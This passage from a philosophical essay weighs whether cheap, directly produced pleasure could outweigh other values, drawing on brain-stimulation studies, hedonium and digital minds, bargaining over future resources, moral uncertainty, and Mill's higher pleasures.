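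*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the clearest case of compulsive use. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her right thalamus to treat chronic pain, and she found that it also produced erotic sensations. According to a passage by her doctors, reprinted in Boing Boing's *Brain implant results in non-stop self-stimulation* (2008), she kept the device at 75 per cent of its maximum amplitude and often added short bursts at full strength. She became aroused but never reached orgasm, and she continued despite episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. At worst, she used the device all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to adjust the dial. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, then soon demanded it back.

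Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. We can't infer from the woman's behaviour that she thought the sensations were worth what she lost. She seems to have thought the opposite when she handed the device over, so anyone inferring her values from her choices has to decide which choices to count.

"How Happy Is Too Happy?", a 2012 paper by Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, describes a calmer case. Doctors had implanted electrodes in a man's nucleus accumbens, an area deep in the forebrain involved in reward, to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. As they raised the voltage, he became happier, until he found the happiness overwhelming. He and his doctor settled on a lower setting. The next day he felt well but asked for a little more happiness for the coming weeks, and the doctor refused. The man wanted more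 pleasure than his treatment required, but only a moderate amount, and he turned down the highest setting when he could have had it.

All these patients were ill, and the current also relieved symptoms for several of them, so their choices are a poor guide to what a healthy person would do with the same device.

### Liking and wanting

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has spent much of his career showing that it is wrong to equate reinforcement with reward and reward with pleasure. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) notes that psychologists tended to do so when Olds and Milner published their results. On that assumption, a rat that presses a lever 5,000 times an hour must be enjoying itself enormously.

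Berridge separates "liking", the pleasure reaction to receiving a reward, from "wanting", the motivation to pursue it. He uses quotation marks because these brain processes need not be conscious. To measure "liking", he puts a taste in a rat's mouth and films its face. Rats lick their lips at sweetness and gape at bitterness, much as human babies do.

In one set of experiments, Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed almost all the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains that process reward. The rats lost their "wanting" for food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still showed "liking" by licking their lips normally when they tasted sugar. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein increased "wanting" without increasing "liking" by stimulating the hypothalamus at sites where the current makes rats eat. The rats ate more, but they licked their lips no more than before when they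 tasted sugar, and some reacted as if it tasted worse.

More recent experiments also show animals pursuing stimulation in ways that are hard to read as enjoyment. *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption* (2024) found that rats would lick an empty bottle if doing so stimulated their central amygdala, and that rats with no need of water drank more of it when it came with stimulation. In *Nucleus accumbens D2-expressing neurons* (2025), Requejo-Mendoza, Arias-Montaño and Gutierrez used light to activate one type of neuron in the nucleus accumbens. This increased self-stimulation but reduced the animals' preference for sugar water. The result may not cleanly separate pursuing a reward from enjoying one, because the light also disrupted the rhythm of the animals' licking, and the disruption eased when the researchers timed the light to match the licking. The animals may have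 drunk less sugar water partly because drinking had become awkward.

Fast pressing therefore has at least three possible explanations besides great pleasure. The current may create "wanting" with little "liking", it may relieve something unpleasant, or it may create an expectation that is never met, as it did for the man trying to recall a memory. These explanations matter for the full-weight premise as well as for cost, because someone who values pleasure gains nothing from a device that only makes them want to use it again, however little it costs to run.

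Berridge's results don't rule out that stimulation through some electrodes feels wonderful. Lip-licking shows how a rat reacts to a taste, and no equivalent test exists for pleasure without a taste. Several patients also reported feeling good. Researchers can increase "liking" itself: when Berridge's group injected opioids into a tiny area of the nucleus accumbens, rats licked their lips more at sugar. But the rats still needed the sugar, which the injection made more enjoyable, and the argument requires producing pleasure with nothing to enjoy.

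### Tolerance and adaptation

Even real pleasure may get more expensive with use, because tolerance makes the same dose less effective each time. Suppose each dose of a drug costs $1, the first gives one unit of pleasure, and each later dose gives 10 per cent less than the one before. The eleventh dose gives 0.35 units, which works out at $2.87 a unit, and by the 45th the price is more than $100 a unit. The total can never exceed ten units. If friendship provides as much value as one unit for $100, the drug is a hundred times cheaper at first but a worse buy from the 45th dose on.

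Many drugs also cause withdrawal, in which the user feels worse than usual once the effect wears off. If each dose in the example causes 0.3 units of misery afterwards, every dose from the thirteenth on does more harm than good.

A break usually restores some of the drug's effect, so this kind of tolerance limits how fast a person can produce pleasure, but not how much they can produce given enough time. A long-lived user who spaced out their doses could keep adding pleasure at close to the original price per unit, and would have plenty of time for friends between doses.

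Adaptation is the general tendency of mood to drift back towards a personal baseline, or set point, after good or bad events. It makes lasting happiness harder to achieve because a person needs repeated improvements to maintain an earlier gain in mood.

Whether electrical stimulation of the brain runs into a limit depends on where the electrode is. Olds found that rats stimulating the hypothalamus for an hour a day kept up the same rate for as many months as he tested them. One rat with constant access pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. The effect did wear off in the forebrain, where a rat that pressed 1,000 times during a one-hour daily session pressed only 1,000 times in total when it had the lever for 24 hours.

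Later work with more precise methods supports the hypothalamic result. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) trained mice to press a lever for laser stimulation of dopamine neurons. The mice did not become sated and slow down, as they do when working for food. *Introducing the PLOS ONE Collection on the neuroscience of reward* summarises a study in which Urstadt and Berridge found that one part of the hypothalamus became more effective for self-stimulation with repeated use.

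All these experiments measure pressing, though. If "wanting" can stay strong, or even grow, while "liking" fades, a subject could keep pressing at a steady rate while feeling less and less pleasure. Robinson and Berridge have long argued that drug addiction works this way. Nobody has shown that the pleasure from an electrode stays constant over months, because nobody has had a good way to measure pleasure in the animals that used one for that long.

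### The case for engineered pleasure

The British philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology and thinks lasting happiness is feasible. *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, an essay setting out his position, calls the rat at its lever a disastrously misleading picture of what would be possible. It calls electrodes and drugs "dirty and inelegant stopgaps" and proposes genetic changes that would raise people's set point, so that their moods would still rise and fall but at a much higher level.

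The essay attributes the set point to evolution. Anxious, dissatisfied ancestors left more descendants than contented ones, so brains evolved mechanisms that cut good moods short. If that is right, adaptation is a feature of our particular brains rather than of pleasure itself, and someone who understood the mechanisms could alter them.

The essay's main evidence is that people get bored of food, drink and sex, but stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres "never palls". Most of the support for this is how often rats press for stimulation, which may reflect "wanting" rather than "liking". The essay discusses this distinction, suggesting that dopamine mediates desire, while opioids acting on another area, the ventral pallidum, produce a bliss that needs nothing further. It notes that animals with unlimited heroin still eat and sleep, whereas animals with unlimited cocaine do little but take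 it and die within a month. This suggests that the most compulsive drug isn't necessarily the most pleasant, though it doesn't show that either group of animals is in bliss.

*Wireheading Done Right*, a 2016 essay that is also sympathetic to the idea, is more concerned with motivation. It accepts that electrodes seem to cause neither tolerance nor withdrawal, but warns that artificial euphoria can reinforce whatever a person happens to be doing and crowd out their other interests. Its author had analysed mood reports from hundreds of thousands of users of a social network, who chose from 176 words for emotions. People who described themselves as "blessed", "blissful" or "loved" tended to stay in positive moods for unexpectedly long. That suggests some good moods are less prone to fall back to the set point, but the people who chose those words may simply have had higher set points already.

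The best support for Pearce may be that some people are cheerful nearly all their lives. Their example shows that a high set point is biologically possible and compatible with working, loving and raising children. It doesn't show that anyone can raise another person's set point to that level, or above that of the happiest people alive today.

If someone developed such a treatment, it could be very cheap. A single procedure that cost $10,000 and lasted 50 years would come to about 55 cents a day. Once people had it, they would have no further treatment to buy until someone invented a better one, so they could spend the rest of their money on other things. A pluralist therefore has little to fear from Pearce's version of cheap pleasure.

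### The price of another unit

The electricity for direct stimulation costs almost nothing. Olds used about 80 microamperes at one volt, for at most half a second per press. A rat that pressed 5,000 times an hour, day and night for a year, would use about 1,750 joules, less than an electric kettle uses in a second. Keeping a brain alive costs far more. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, about 250,000 times the power of Olds's current, and the person also needs food, shelter and surgery to implant the electrodes.

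Somebody who is alive anyway already meets most of those requirements, so using a device like Olds's mainly takes time. Trujillo-Pisanty, Conover and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage*, measured how rats respond to the time required. A rat had to hold down a lever for a set time to earn stimulation of its dopamine neurons, and could groom, explore or rest instead. Rats spent almost all their time working for strong stimulation when it could be earned quickly, and a smaller share as the required time increased.

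That pattern suggests an elasticity of substitution above 1, but Rossi's experiment with mice suggests the opposite. When the researchers changed the number of presses required for each stimulation, the mice adjusted their pressing as if to keep the rate of stimulation steady. An animal that presses more when each stimulation requires more presses, and less when it requires fewer, has an elasticity below 1 over that range. The two experiments used different tasks, and neither offered the animals anything like a friend or an interesting problem. But they show that even rodents don't always put more effort into stimulation when it becomes easier to get.

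The reward from each moment of stimulation also has a ceiling. Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues describe earlier work by Simmons and Gallistel, who raised the frequency of the electrical pulses and inferred from rats' choices how much the stimulation was worth to them. The value rose and then levelled off, even though the neurons under the electrode could still fire faster. If pleasure follows the same curve, one brain can produce only a limited amount per second, and therefore only a limited amount in a lifetime.

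Stimulation can supply a great deal of pleasure at a low price, but evidence from living brains doesn't suggest that the supply is unlimited. An agent that wanted more pleasure than one brain could hold would have to pay for more brains or produce the pleasure in something else. Someone concerned only with their own life faces a hard limit on pleasure, so a low enough price leaves them money for other values. Whether they also have time left depends on the device. Pressing a lever takes up hours that friendship needs, but an implant that lifts a person's mood in the background might take none.

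## Simulated minds and the division of a very large future

An agent that wants more pleasure than one brain can experience might get it from simulated minds, meaning computer programs that feel what a person or an animal would feel. Nobody knows whether such programs are possible or what they would cost. But there are reasons to think they would avoid most of the limits of living brains.

### How simulation could make pleasure cheaper

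*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes nine ways in which digital minds might get more well-being out of a given amount of resources than humans do. The simplest is copying. Once somebody has designed one happy mind, they can run as many copies as they have computers for. Each copy might also take fewer resources to run than a human needs to stay alive, since it needs no food, housing or medicine. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one human needs for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which would be 120 months of life instead of one.

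Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might also fit thousands of years of experience into a calendar year. This would raise the limit on how much pleasure one individual can have, which matters to someone who cares only about their own life and may gain nothing from copies. It would do little to reduce the computing needed for each year of experience, because a mind that runs twice as fast needs about twice as much hardware.

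Boredom and tolerance might disappear too. Shulman and Bostrom, like Pearce, attribute both to evolution, and engineers could leave them out of a mind designed from scratch. More speculatively, such a mind might feel pleasures more intense than any human's. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its remaining chances to reproduce, whereas no single meal or mating adds nearly as many. Natural selection may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, and an engineer wouldn't have to keep that imbalance.

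Simulation might also let other goods be produced with fewer resources. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could have more and deeper friendships than humans do, and could pursue projects without losing motivation. Pleasure would probably still need fewer resources than friendship, because a friendship takes at least two minds that remember and understand each other, while a pleasant sensation may take only part of one. Much of the human brain, for example, processes detailed vision, which blind people lack without being any less conscious. But the difference between simulated pleasure and simulated friendship could be much smaller than the difference between simulated pleasure and ordinary human friendship.

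### What the low price assumes

Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious. The main view supporting this is functionalism, which holds that a mental state depends on what the parts of a system do rather than what they are made of. The philosopher David Chalmers supports a similar conclusion with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person behaves and talks exactly as before, so it would be strange if their experience had faded without their noticing.

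The main view against conscious simulations is that consciousness depends on the biology of the brain. John Searle, its best-known defender, pointed out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. If he is right, running a program would produce no pleasure, even if it output a perfectly detailed description of bliss.

This dispute is unresolved. Chalmers's thought experiment is about a system that copies a whole brain, neuron by neuron. Even if he is right about that system, his argument gives less reason to think that a program designed to produce the most pleasure with the least computation would be conscious. As engineers cut the computation, the program may become less like anything we know to be conscious.

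Copying a happy mind adds pleasure only if the copies count separately. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might be a new person or a further instance of the original. A hedonist may not care which, since on that view the amount of pleasure matters and not whose it is. But someone could deny that running the same happy hour a thousand times produces a thousand happy hours. This would rule out exact copying, the cheapest method, although an engineer could perhaps get around the problem by making each run slightly different at little extra cost. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a commentary on Shulman and Bostrom's paper, objects that the paper conflates the claim that one digital mind could benefit more than a human with the claim that a large number of them could do so collectively. Only the second claim depends on whether copies count separately.

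There also has to be a way to measure how intense a simulated pleasure is. Carl Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) suggests using the choices a mind makes and the amount of neural machinery involved. Choices are an unreliable guide for the same reason that lever pressing is, and an engineer could easily write a program that gave up everything else for a signal it didn't enjoy. Some people also doubt that pleasure can keep getting more intense. The Center for Reducing Suffering mentions an Epicurean view that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. On that view, once a mind was free of pain, engineers could add pleasure only by creating more such minds.

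### Hedonium

Shulman's 2012 post introduced the word "hedonium" for computing hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. Wei Dai's "orgasmium" is the same idea. The EA Forum's entry *Hedonium* distinguishes it from "utilitronium", which can mean matter arranged to produce the most of whatever is valuable, such as satisfied preferences.

The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, enough to power 2 × 10²⁵ brains at 20 watts each. That is more than a million billion times the number of people alive. Improvements in efficiency would raise the figure, and the galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars. Shulman concludes that if a civilisation spread through the galaxy and devoted even a modest share of its resources to hedonium, human and animal life on Earth would barely affect the total.

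Shulman also names the opposite, "dolorium", which produces as much pain as possible, and expects it to be about equally efficient. A commenter objected that pleasure should be harder to make because far more physical states are deadly than healthy. Shulman replied that evolution tied pain to injury in animals, but designers of artificial minds would not have to copy that link. Simon Knutsson noted in a reply to the post that energy efficiency leaves out the cost of making the optimised hardware and software. In a very large future, the design cost would be spread across so many copies that it would hardly matter, but the cost of building each computer would not shrink in the same way.

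Some particular arrangement of matter might be vastly better than the rest on views other than hedonism, too. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that value per unit of resources probably has a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few cases far exceed almost all the others. Wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers follow this pattern, and experiences may too. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments before his epileptic seizures. In a survey that asked people to compare their two most intense experiences, more than half rated the first at least twice as intense as the second.

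This matters most on views where value is linear, meaning that twice the resources can produce twice the value. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living in and around our solar system. On a linear view, it would have almost none of the value that humanity could achieve with the 20 billion galaxies within reach. If the best use of resources is far better than most others, even filling all those galaxies with flourishing people could achieve far less than devoting them to that use.

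This gives some support to a general version of the cheapness premise, in which one good yields far more value than others for the same resources, but it doesn't show that the good is pleasure. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a universe of "happiness machines" would lose nearly everything of value if knowledge, friendship and autonomy matter, and that a universe of people with rich lives would be a tremendous waste if only conscious experience matters. They also suggest that the value of the future may be many factors multiplied together. For example, six factors that score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of only 0.02. Hedonium would score very well on happiness and close to zero on several other factors.

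Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) expresses more doubt that the best uses of resources are so much better than others. It calls the best use, whatever that turns out to be, "valorium", and questions whether valorium is more than a thousand times as good as the average of the other worthwhile uses that people are likely to choose. People don't arrange matter at random, so the fact that most possible arrangements are worthless is little evidence about the value of the ones they will choose. Car factories reliably produce cars, even though most ways of putting metal together don't make a car.

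The essay also cites evidence against the fat tail. Perceived brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasant feelings may do the same. In that case, each tenfold increase in the cause of a pleasure adds only the same fixed amount to the feeling. But even if this holds within each kind of pleasure, some kinds could still be far better than others.

One of the essay's thought experiments offers a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best experience possible, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about one part in 1,200 of ten years, so preferring the ten years implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as your own best. Most people would choose the ten years or be unsure, according to the essay, but this may only be because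 they can't imagine the alternative. The essay is agnostic about the whole question, and presents even less basis for a judgment about goods such as the appreciation of beauty.

### Whether a limit on value helps

Most people would not swap a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something better, however good the prize. This suggests that value is bounded, meaning no possible world can contain more than some fixed amount. A bound would seem to defeat the argument that unlimited pleasure could outweigh all other values, since more pleasure would eventually add almost no value.

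The effect of a bound on value depends on what the bound applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe already contains a vast number of alien civilisations, then humanity can add only a tiny fraction to the total. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. Suppose x units of pleasure have a value of 1 − 1/(1 + x), which never reaches 1. If there are already a trillion units elsewhere, the thousandth unit we add is worth about two parts in a billion less than the first. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that such a view is linear in practice.

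The same reasoning undermines a pluralist's attempt to protect each value by multiplying them together. If the universe already contains vast amounts of both friendship and pleasure, adding a unit of either changes their product by a nearly constant amount. The pluralist then acts as if maximising a weighted sum, and puts all available resources into one good. Bounding the value of the whole universe also makes our decisions depend on how well distant aliens are doing, which Forethought considers absurd.

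A bound could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. That view can treat common-sense utopia as nearly ideal, but its implications depend on how goods and bads combine. Suppose the agent counts them separately, with a limit on each, and treats them symmetrically. Goods soon approach their limit, after which more of them add very little value. But suffering on the scale of the utopia's happiness in just one star system in 10²² could cancel more than half the value of everything else. An agent with these values would stop making hedonium quite early and devote its remaining effort to preventing suffering.

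If the agent subtracts bads from goods before applying the limit, a little suffering no longer ruins the future. But a future in which millions of galaxies of happiness exactly balance a million galaxies of suffering would then have no value, and adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make that future mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this hard to believe.

They conclude that, on most plausible views, a future must meet a demanding standard to count as near-best. But their argument covers only views on which any two options can be compared and each can be given a number. This leaves out pluralists who think that some amounts of friendship and pleasure can't be compared.

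### A bargain between two parties

More than one agent may control the future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a world in which most people want a common-sense utopia and a smaller group wants as much total well-being as possible. The first group could take the Milky Way and the second could take all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get almost everything they wanted.

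Suppose two parties make such a bargain over 100 units of resources. One values pleasure linearly, so with p units it reaches p per cent of its maximum. The other has many wants, all of them satiable, and with q units it reaches a fraction 1 − 0.01^q of its maximum. It reaches 90 per cent with half a unit, 99 per cent with one unit and 99.99 per cent with two.

If the two parties fight, and each has an even chance of taking everything, each can expect about 50 per cent of its maximum. If they agree to give 99 units to the first party and one to the second, each is certain to get 99 per cent of its maximum. Shulman and Bostrom propose a more lopsided split, in which digital minds get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. They estimate that humans could still get over 90 per cent of what they want, because the total would be so much larger than today's wealth.

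A single maximiser that adds up both parties' values need not choose the 99–1 split. Suppose the second party's complete satisfaction is worth 100 units of value. What the maximiser does depends on how much value it gets from each unit of resources it spends on pleasure:

| Value of pleasure per unit of resources | Resources for the second party | How much of its maximum it reaches |
|---|---|---|
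| 1 | 1.33 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 0.33 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

In the first row, the maximiser gives the second party slightly more than the bargain does. In the last row, it gives the second party nothing, because spending everything on pleasure yields 100,000 units of value, while the 99–1 split yields 99,099. The second party gets nothing whenever a unit of resources spent on pleasure is worth more than about 460 units of value.

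The bargain doesn't depend on this figure, because the parties compare each offer with what they would get otherwise, without adding their values together. The economist John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the split that maximises the product of their gains. If both would get nothing without a deal, the second party gets 1.33 units under his rule in all three rows, since making pleasure a thousand times more valuable multiplies every possible product by a thousand, and the same split still has the largest product.

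But the second party needs some power to bargain with. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith observes that an agent that cares only about hedonium has a reason to use the atoms in human bodies too. Such an agent would keep to the deal only while breaking it would lose the agent more than one unit was worth. Carlsmith thinks people can do better by giving some weight to what others want and respecting what belongs to them. He imagines a law-abiding group who fill their back gardens with paperclips. A liberal society leaves them alone, even though the gardens could hold something more valuable.

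Shulman and Bostrom accept that the deal would be hard to keep. One of their suggestions is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. Bargaining also carries risks. A commenter on Shulman's post warned that if a powerful group cared a great deal about pleasure and pain, its rivals could extort resources from it by threatening to make dolorium.

It is also unclear how many people would take the first party's side. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that people who became vastly richer might spend almost everything on whatever they value linearly, a point close to Wei Dai's about values that scale. That might be pleasure, but it could equally be owning galaxies as collector's items. So far, great wealth hasn't led the world's billionaires to give away most of what it could earn. They have about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent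 return, and they give away about $50 billion.

### Uncertainty about which theory is true

A single person who is unsure which theory of value is correct can face the same division. A common proposal is to treat this uncertainty like any other and maximise expected moral value, weighting each theory by the probability that it is true.

Suppose someone is 99 per cent confident in the second party's values and only 1 per cent confident that value is linear in pleasure. Under the proposal, they would still devote all their resources to pleasure if each unit of resources yielded more than about 46,000 units of value, compared with 460 for the maximiser that added both values at full weight. Their confidence in ordinary values raises the threshold 99-fold, but they would still devote nothing to those values if pleasure took few enough resources to produce.

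Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, prove a result of this kind for theories about the value of populations. According to the Total View, the value of a world is the sum of everyone's well-being, while according to the Average View it is the average. They consider choices such as whether to make sacrifices now to settle other planets. If the populations at stake are large enough, maximising expected moral value gives the same answer as the Total View or a closely related view, even for someone who thinks the Total View is almost certainly false. They think real choices may well involve populations that large. The result covers well-being of any kind, so it favours hedonium only for someone who also gives some credence to hedonism. But if almost any credence in the Total View is enough, a small credence in hedonism may be enough as well.

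The usual reply is that different theories' values can't be added up, because they don't share a unit. Greaves and Ord compare four people with a well-being of 50 each to 16 people with 25 each. The second population's total well-being is 400 instead of 200, but its average is lower by 25. Someone with equal confidence in the Total View and the Average View would therefore favour the second population by half of 200 minus half of 25. But we can multiply all the Average View's numbers by a million without changing the theory, and the same calculation then favours the first population. Anyone who uses expected moral value has to justify an exchange rate between the theories.

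One option is to assume that the difference in value between extinction and the best future we could achieve is the same on every theory. In the bargaining example, this would make all the pleasure worth 100, the same as the second party's complete satisfaction. Someone 99 per cent confident in the second party's values would then give them 2.33 units of resources, more than the bargain does. But MacAskill and Moorhouse object that the exchange rate between theories would depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part we could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this rule, people making choices on a familiar scale should then have given unbounded theories a billionth of their previous weight, which seems absurd.

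Another method adjusts each theory's numbers so that they vary equally across the possible outcomes. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) calls a version of this "variance voting". A third sets the exchange rate between two theories using matters on which they seem to agree, such as how bad suffering is. MacAskill and Moorhouse test the methods on a choice between two gambles. The safer one very probably leads to a common-sense utopia. The riskier one has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. Equalising the stakes between extinction and the best future strongly favours the safer gamble, equalising variance slightly favours it, and matching theories where they seem to agree favours the riskier one. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim to know which method is right, but they think the more plausible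 ones give unbounded theories more influence over how good the future could be.

A person could avoid exchange rates by following only the theory they find most probable. Greaves and Ord point out that if that theory has a probability of only 10 per cent, the person may choose an option they are 90 per cent sure is much worse than another. Shulman and Bostrom prefer to set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if digital minds would probably make better use of them. This is more like a bargain between the theories. The 99–1 split achieves 99 per cent of what is valuable under each theory.

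Letting the theory with the highest stakes decide could also count against pleasure. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes someone who takes seriously the idea that the best use of resources is a thousand times better than ordinary uses. That person should also give some credence to the idea that it is a hundred thousand times better, or ten billion times. A 1 per cent chance of a thousandfold advantage adds 10 to the expected multiple, and a 0.1 per cent chance of a hundred-thousandfold advantage adds 100. If the probabilities keep falling more slowly than the multiples rise, the expected value has no finite limit. Hedonium would then lose out to anything that an improbable theory placed even further above ordinary goods, just as friendship lost out to hedonium.

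## Whether enough of a small good outweighs any greater good

Most of the calculations in which pleasure outweighs everything else, from the shopper with $600 to the reachable galaxies, add up small amounts of pleasure until the total is large enough. People reason this way about many things. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) imagine someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen, but who would presumably choose Copenhagen if that trip were extended by enough days. They call this the Archimedean property, after a similar property of numbers: any positive number, however small, will exceed any number you choose if you add it to itself enough times. The argument that cheap pleasure outweighs all other values assumes that pleasure has this property in relation to friendship, knowledge and whole human lives.

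### The oyster

In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates asks Protarchus about a life that contains the greatest pleasures but no thought. Without true opinion, Protarchus would not know that he was enjoying himself. Without memory he could not recall past pleasures, and without calculation he could not predict future ones. Socrates concludes that this would be the life of a shellfish such as an oyster, or of a jellyfish in some translations. *The jellyfish's pleasures*, an article on the passage, reads it as arguing that a life without thought could not be the most pleasant. On that reading, Plato doubts that a mindless creature could have a huge amount of pleasure, so he isn't weighing such an amount against wisdom. He leaves open whether the creature's small pleasures could outweigh wisdom if they lasted long enough.

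The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart considered this question in 1927. As Kraut (2017) recounts in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, McTaggart compared a million years of the best human life with an "oyster-like" life that has very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. He held that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough, and a million times better if it lasted even longer.

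Crisp (1997), in a guidebook to John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism*, presented the comparison as a choice between two lives. You are a soul in heaven, waiting for a life on Earth. An angel offers you the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, enjoy success and good company, and die at 77. The alternative is the life of an oyster, whose only pleasure is mild, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. The angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like.

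Suppose Haydn's life is worth 10,000 units of value and each year of the oyster's life is worth 0.001. The two lives are equally good if the oyster lives for 10 million years, and the oyster's is better if it lives any longer. After ten trillion years, the oyster's life is a million times better, which is McTaggart's figure. If each of the oyster's years is worth less, it only takes longer to reach these points.

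Many people would choose Haydn's life anyway. It is hard to know how much weight to give this reaction, because it barely changes with the length of the other life. Someone who turns down 10 million years would probably have turned down a thousand, and would also turn down a trillion, without a clear picture of any of them. McTaggart's defenders can say that such people compare a typical year of each life and ignore the number of years. Haydn's defenders can reply that there is nothing more to picture, since every further year is the same as the last.

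The British philosopher Derek Parfit compared two lives he might live. In the Century of Ecstasy, he would live for another 100 years of extremely high quality. In the Drab Eternity, he would live for ever, but his life would always be barely worth living, and its only good things would be muzak and potatoes. Parfit accepted that each drab day would have some value for him, but denied that any number of them could be as good for him as the Century of Ecstasy.

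Kraut considers the possibility that an oyster's goods don't add up over time, because it has no idea of itself as a creature that lasts. A longer life would then not give it a larger total. By the same reasoning, a week of pain would be no worse for such a creature than a minute of it, which is hard to accept. The reasoning also wouldn't apply to a pleasure device for humans, because they remember yesterday and plan for tomorrow.

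All these cases compare mild pleasure with a much richer life, but directly produced pleasure might be extremely intense. Someone who prefers the Century of Ecstasy because it feels so much better than potatoes has a reason to want the device. To keep friendship from being outweighed, a pluralist has to claim that no amount of mere pleasure, however intense, makes up for losing it.

### Mill's higher pleasures

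Mill made a claim of that kind about pleasures of the intellect, the feelings and the imagination. His predecessor Jeremy Bentham had measured the value of a pleasure by its intensity and duration. On Bentham's view, two minutes of a pleasure are worth as much as one minute of a pleasure twice as intense, so enough time as an oyster makes up for missing Haydn's life. Mill added quality to these measures. One pleasure is higher than another, he wrote, if people who know both "would not resign it for any quantity of the other pleasure". Crisp takes this to mean that a single pleasure of Haydn's, such as conducting a symphony at the ceremony for his Oxford degree, could be worth more than any amount of the oyster's.

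Whether a pleasure is "higher" depends on what one compares it with. Crisp would not give up the taste of a particular café's cappuccino for any amount of scratching an itch, and would not give up reading philosophy for any amount of that cappuccino. The cappuccino is therefore a higher pleasure than scratching an itch but a lower one than reading philosophy.

But refusing to trade one pleasure for any amount of another need not show that the first is higher. *Varieties of Hedonism* (2002) quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who would not give up reading fiction for any amount of chocolate, or chocolate for any amount of fiction. The two can't each be higher than the other. She may want some of both, like the agent that multiplied its values together and never gave up any of them completely.

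Mill's test also covers less than it seems to. His full wording limits the quantity of the lower pleasure to what the judges' "nature is capable of", and no human is capable of 10 million years of anything. Suppose a woman would give up philosophy for 200 years of warm baths but can live for only 90. She will refuse every offer that anyone could make her, so philosophy will pass Mill's test, even though a finite amount of warm baths would outweigh it for her.

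A common worry is that a judge who loves philosophy may not care enough about physical pleasure to appreciate the alternative. Crisp answers that many philosophers he knows enjoy physical pleasures too. That is a fair answer for ordinary pleasures such as whisky, but none of these philosophers has experienced a pleasure stronger than any that occurs naturally, so they aren't competent to judge the device.

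Crisp returned to the subject in *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), with the example of a woman who has enjoyed both an ice-cold lemonade and *Pride and Prejudice*. She says she could never enjoy any amount of lemonade as much as the novel, because she enjoyed the novel for its wit, its syntax and its drawing of character. A longer drink contains no more of these than a short one. Crisp then lets the angel also alter your desires, so that you would want the oyster's pleasures far more strongly than Haydn's, both before and during your life as an oyster. He concedes that a hedonist who ties enjoyment to desire must then call the oyster's life better for you. So if Haydn's pleasures are superior only because of what people now want, someone could end that superiority by changing what people want, which may be easier than writing symphonies.

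### Strong and weak superiority

Mill's idea has a stronger and a weaker form. One good is strongly superior to another if any amount of the first is better than any amount of the second. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that virtue was probably superior to pleasure in this way. One good is weakly superior to another if some amount of the first is better than any amount of the second. The philosopher James Griffin suggested that fifty years with satisfying relationships, understanding, beauty and accomplishment outrank any number of years with only a slight surplus of simple pleasure over pain. This requires only weak superiority, because he did not claim that a single minute of such a life would also outrank them.

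If friendship had strong superiority over pleasure, a rational person would give up every pleasure they will ever have for one more minute with a friend, and few friendships are worth that much. Under weak superiority, a good dinner can be worth more than a short chat with a friend, but no number of dinners could be worth as much as a lifetime of friendship.

Kraut thinks some human goods are superior to the oyster's in the weak sense, and that experience of both makes this self-evident, so it needs no further explanation. He compares a student who writes many C papers with one who writes fewer A papers. The first is the worse student no matter how many more papers they write. The comparison isn't very close, because we judge students by the standard of their work and not by their total marks. A further C paper may even lower our opinion of a student, whereas a life isn't made worse by a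 further mild pleasure.

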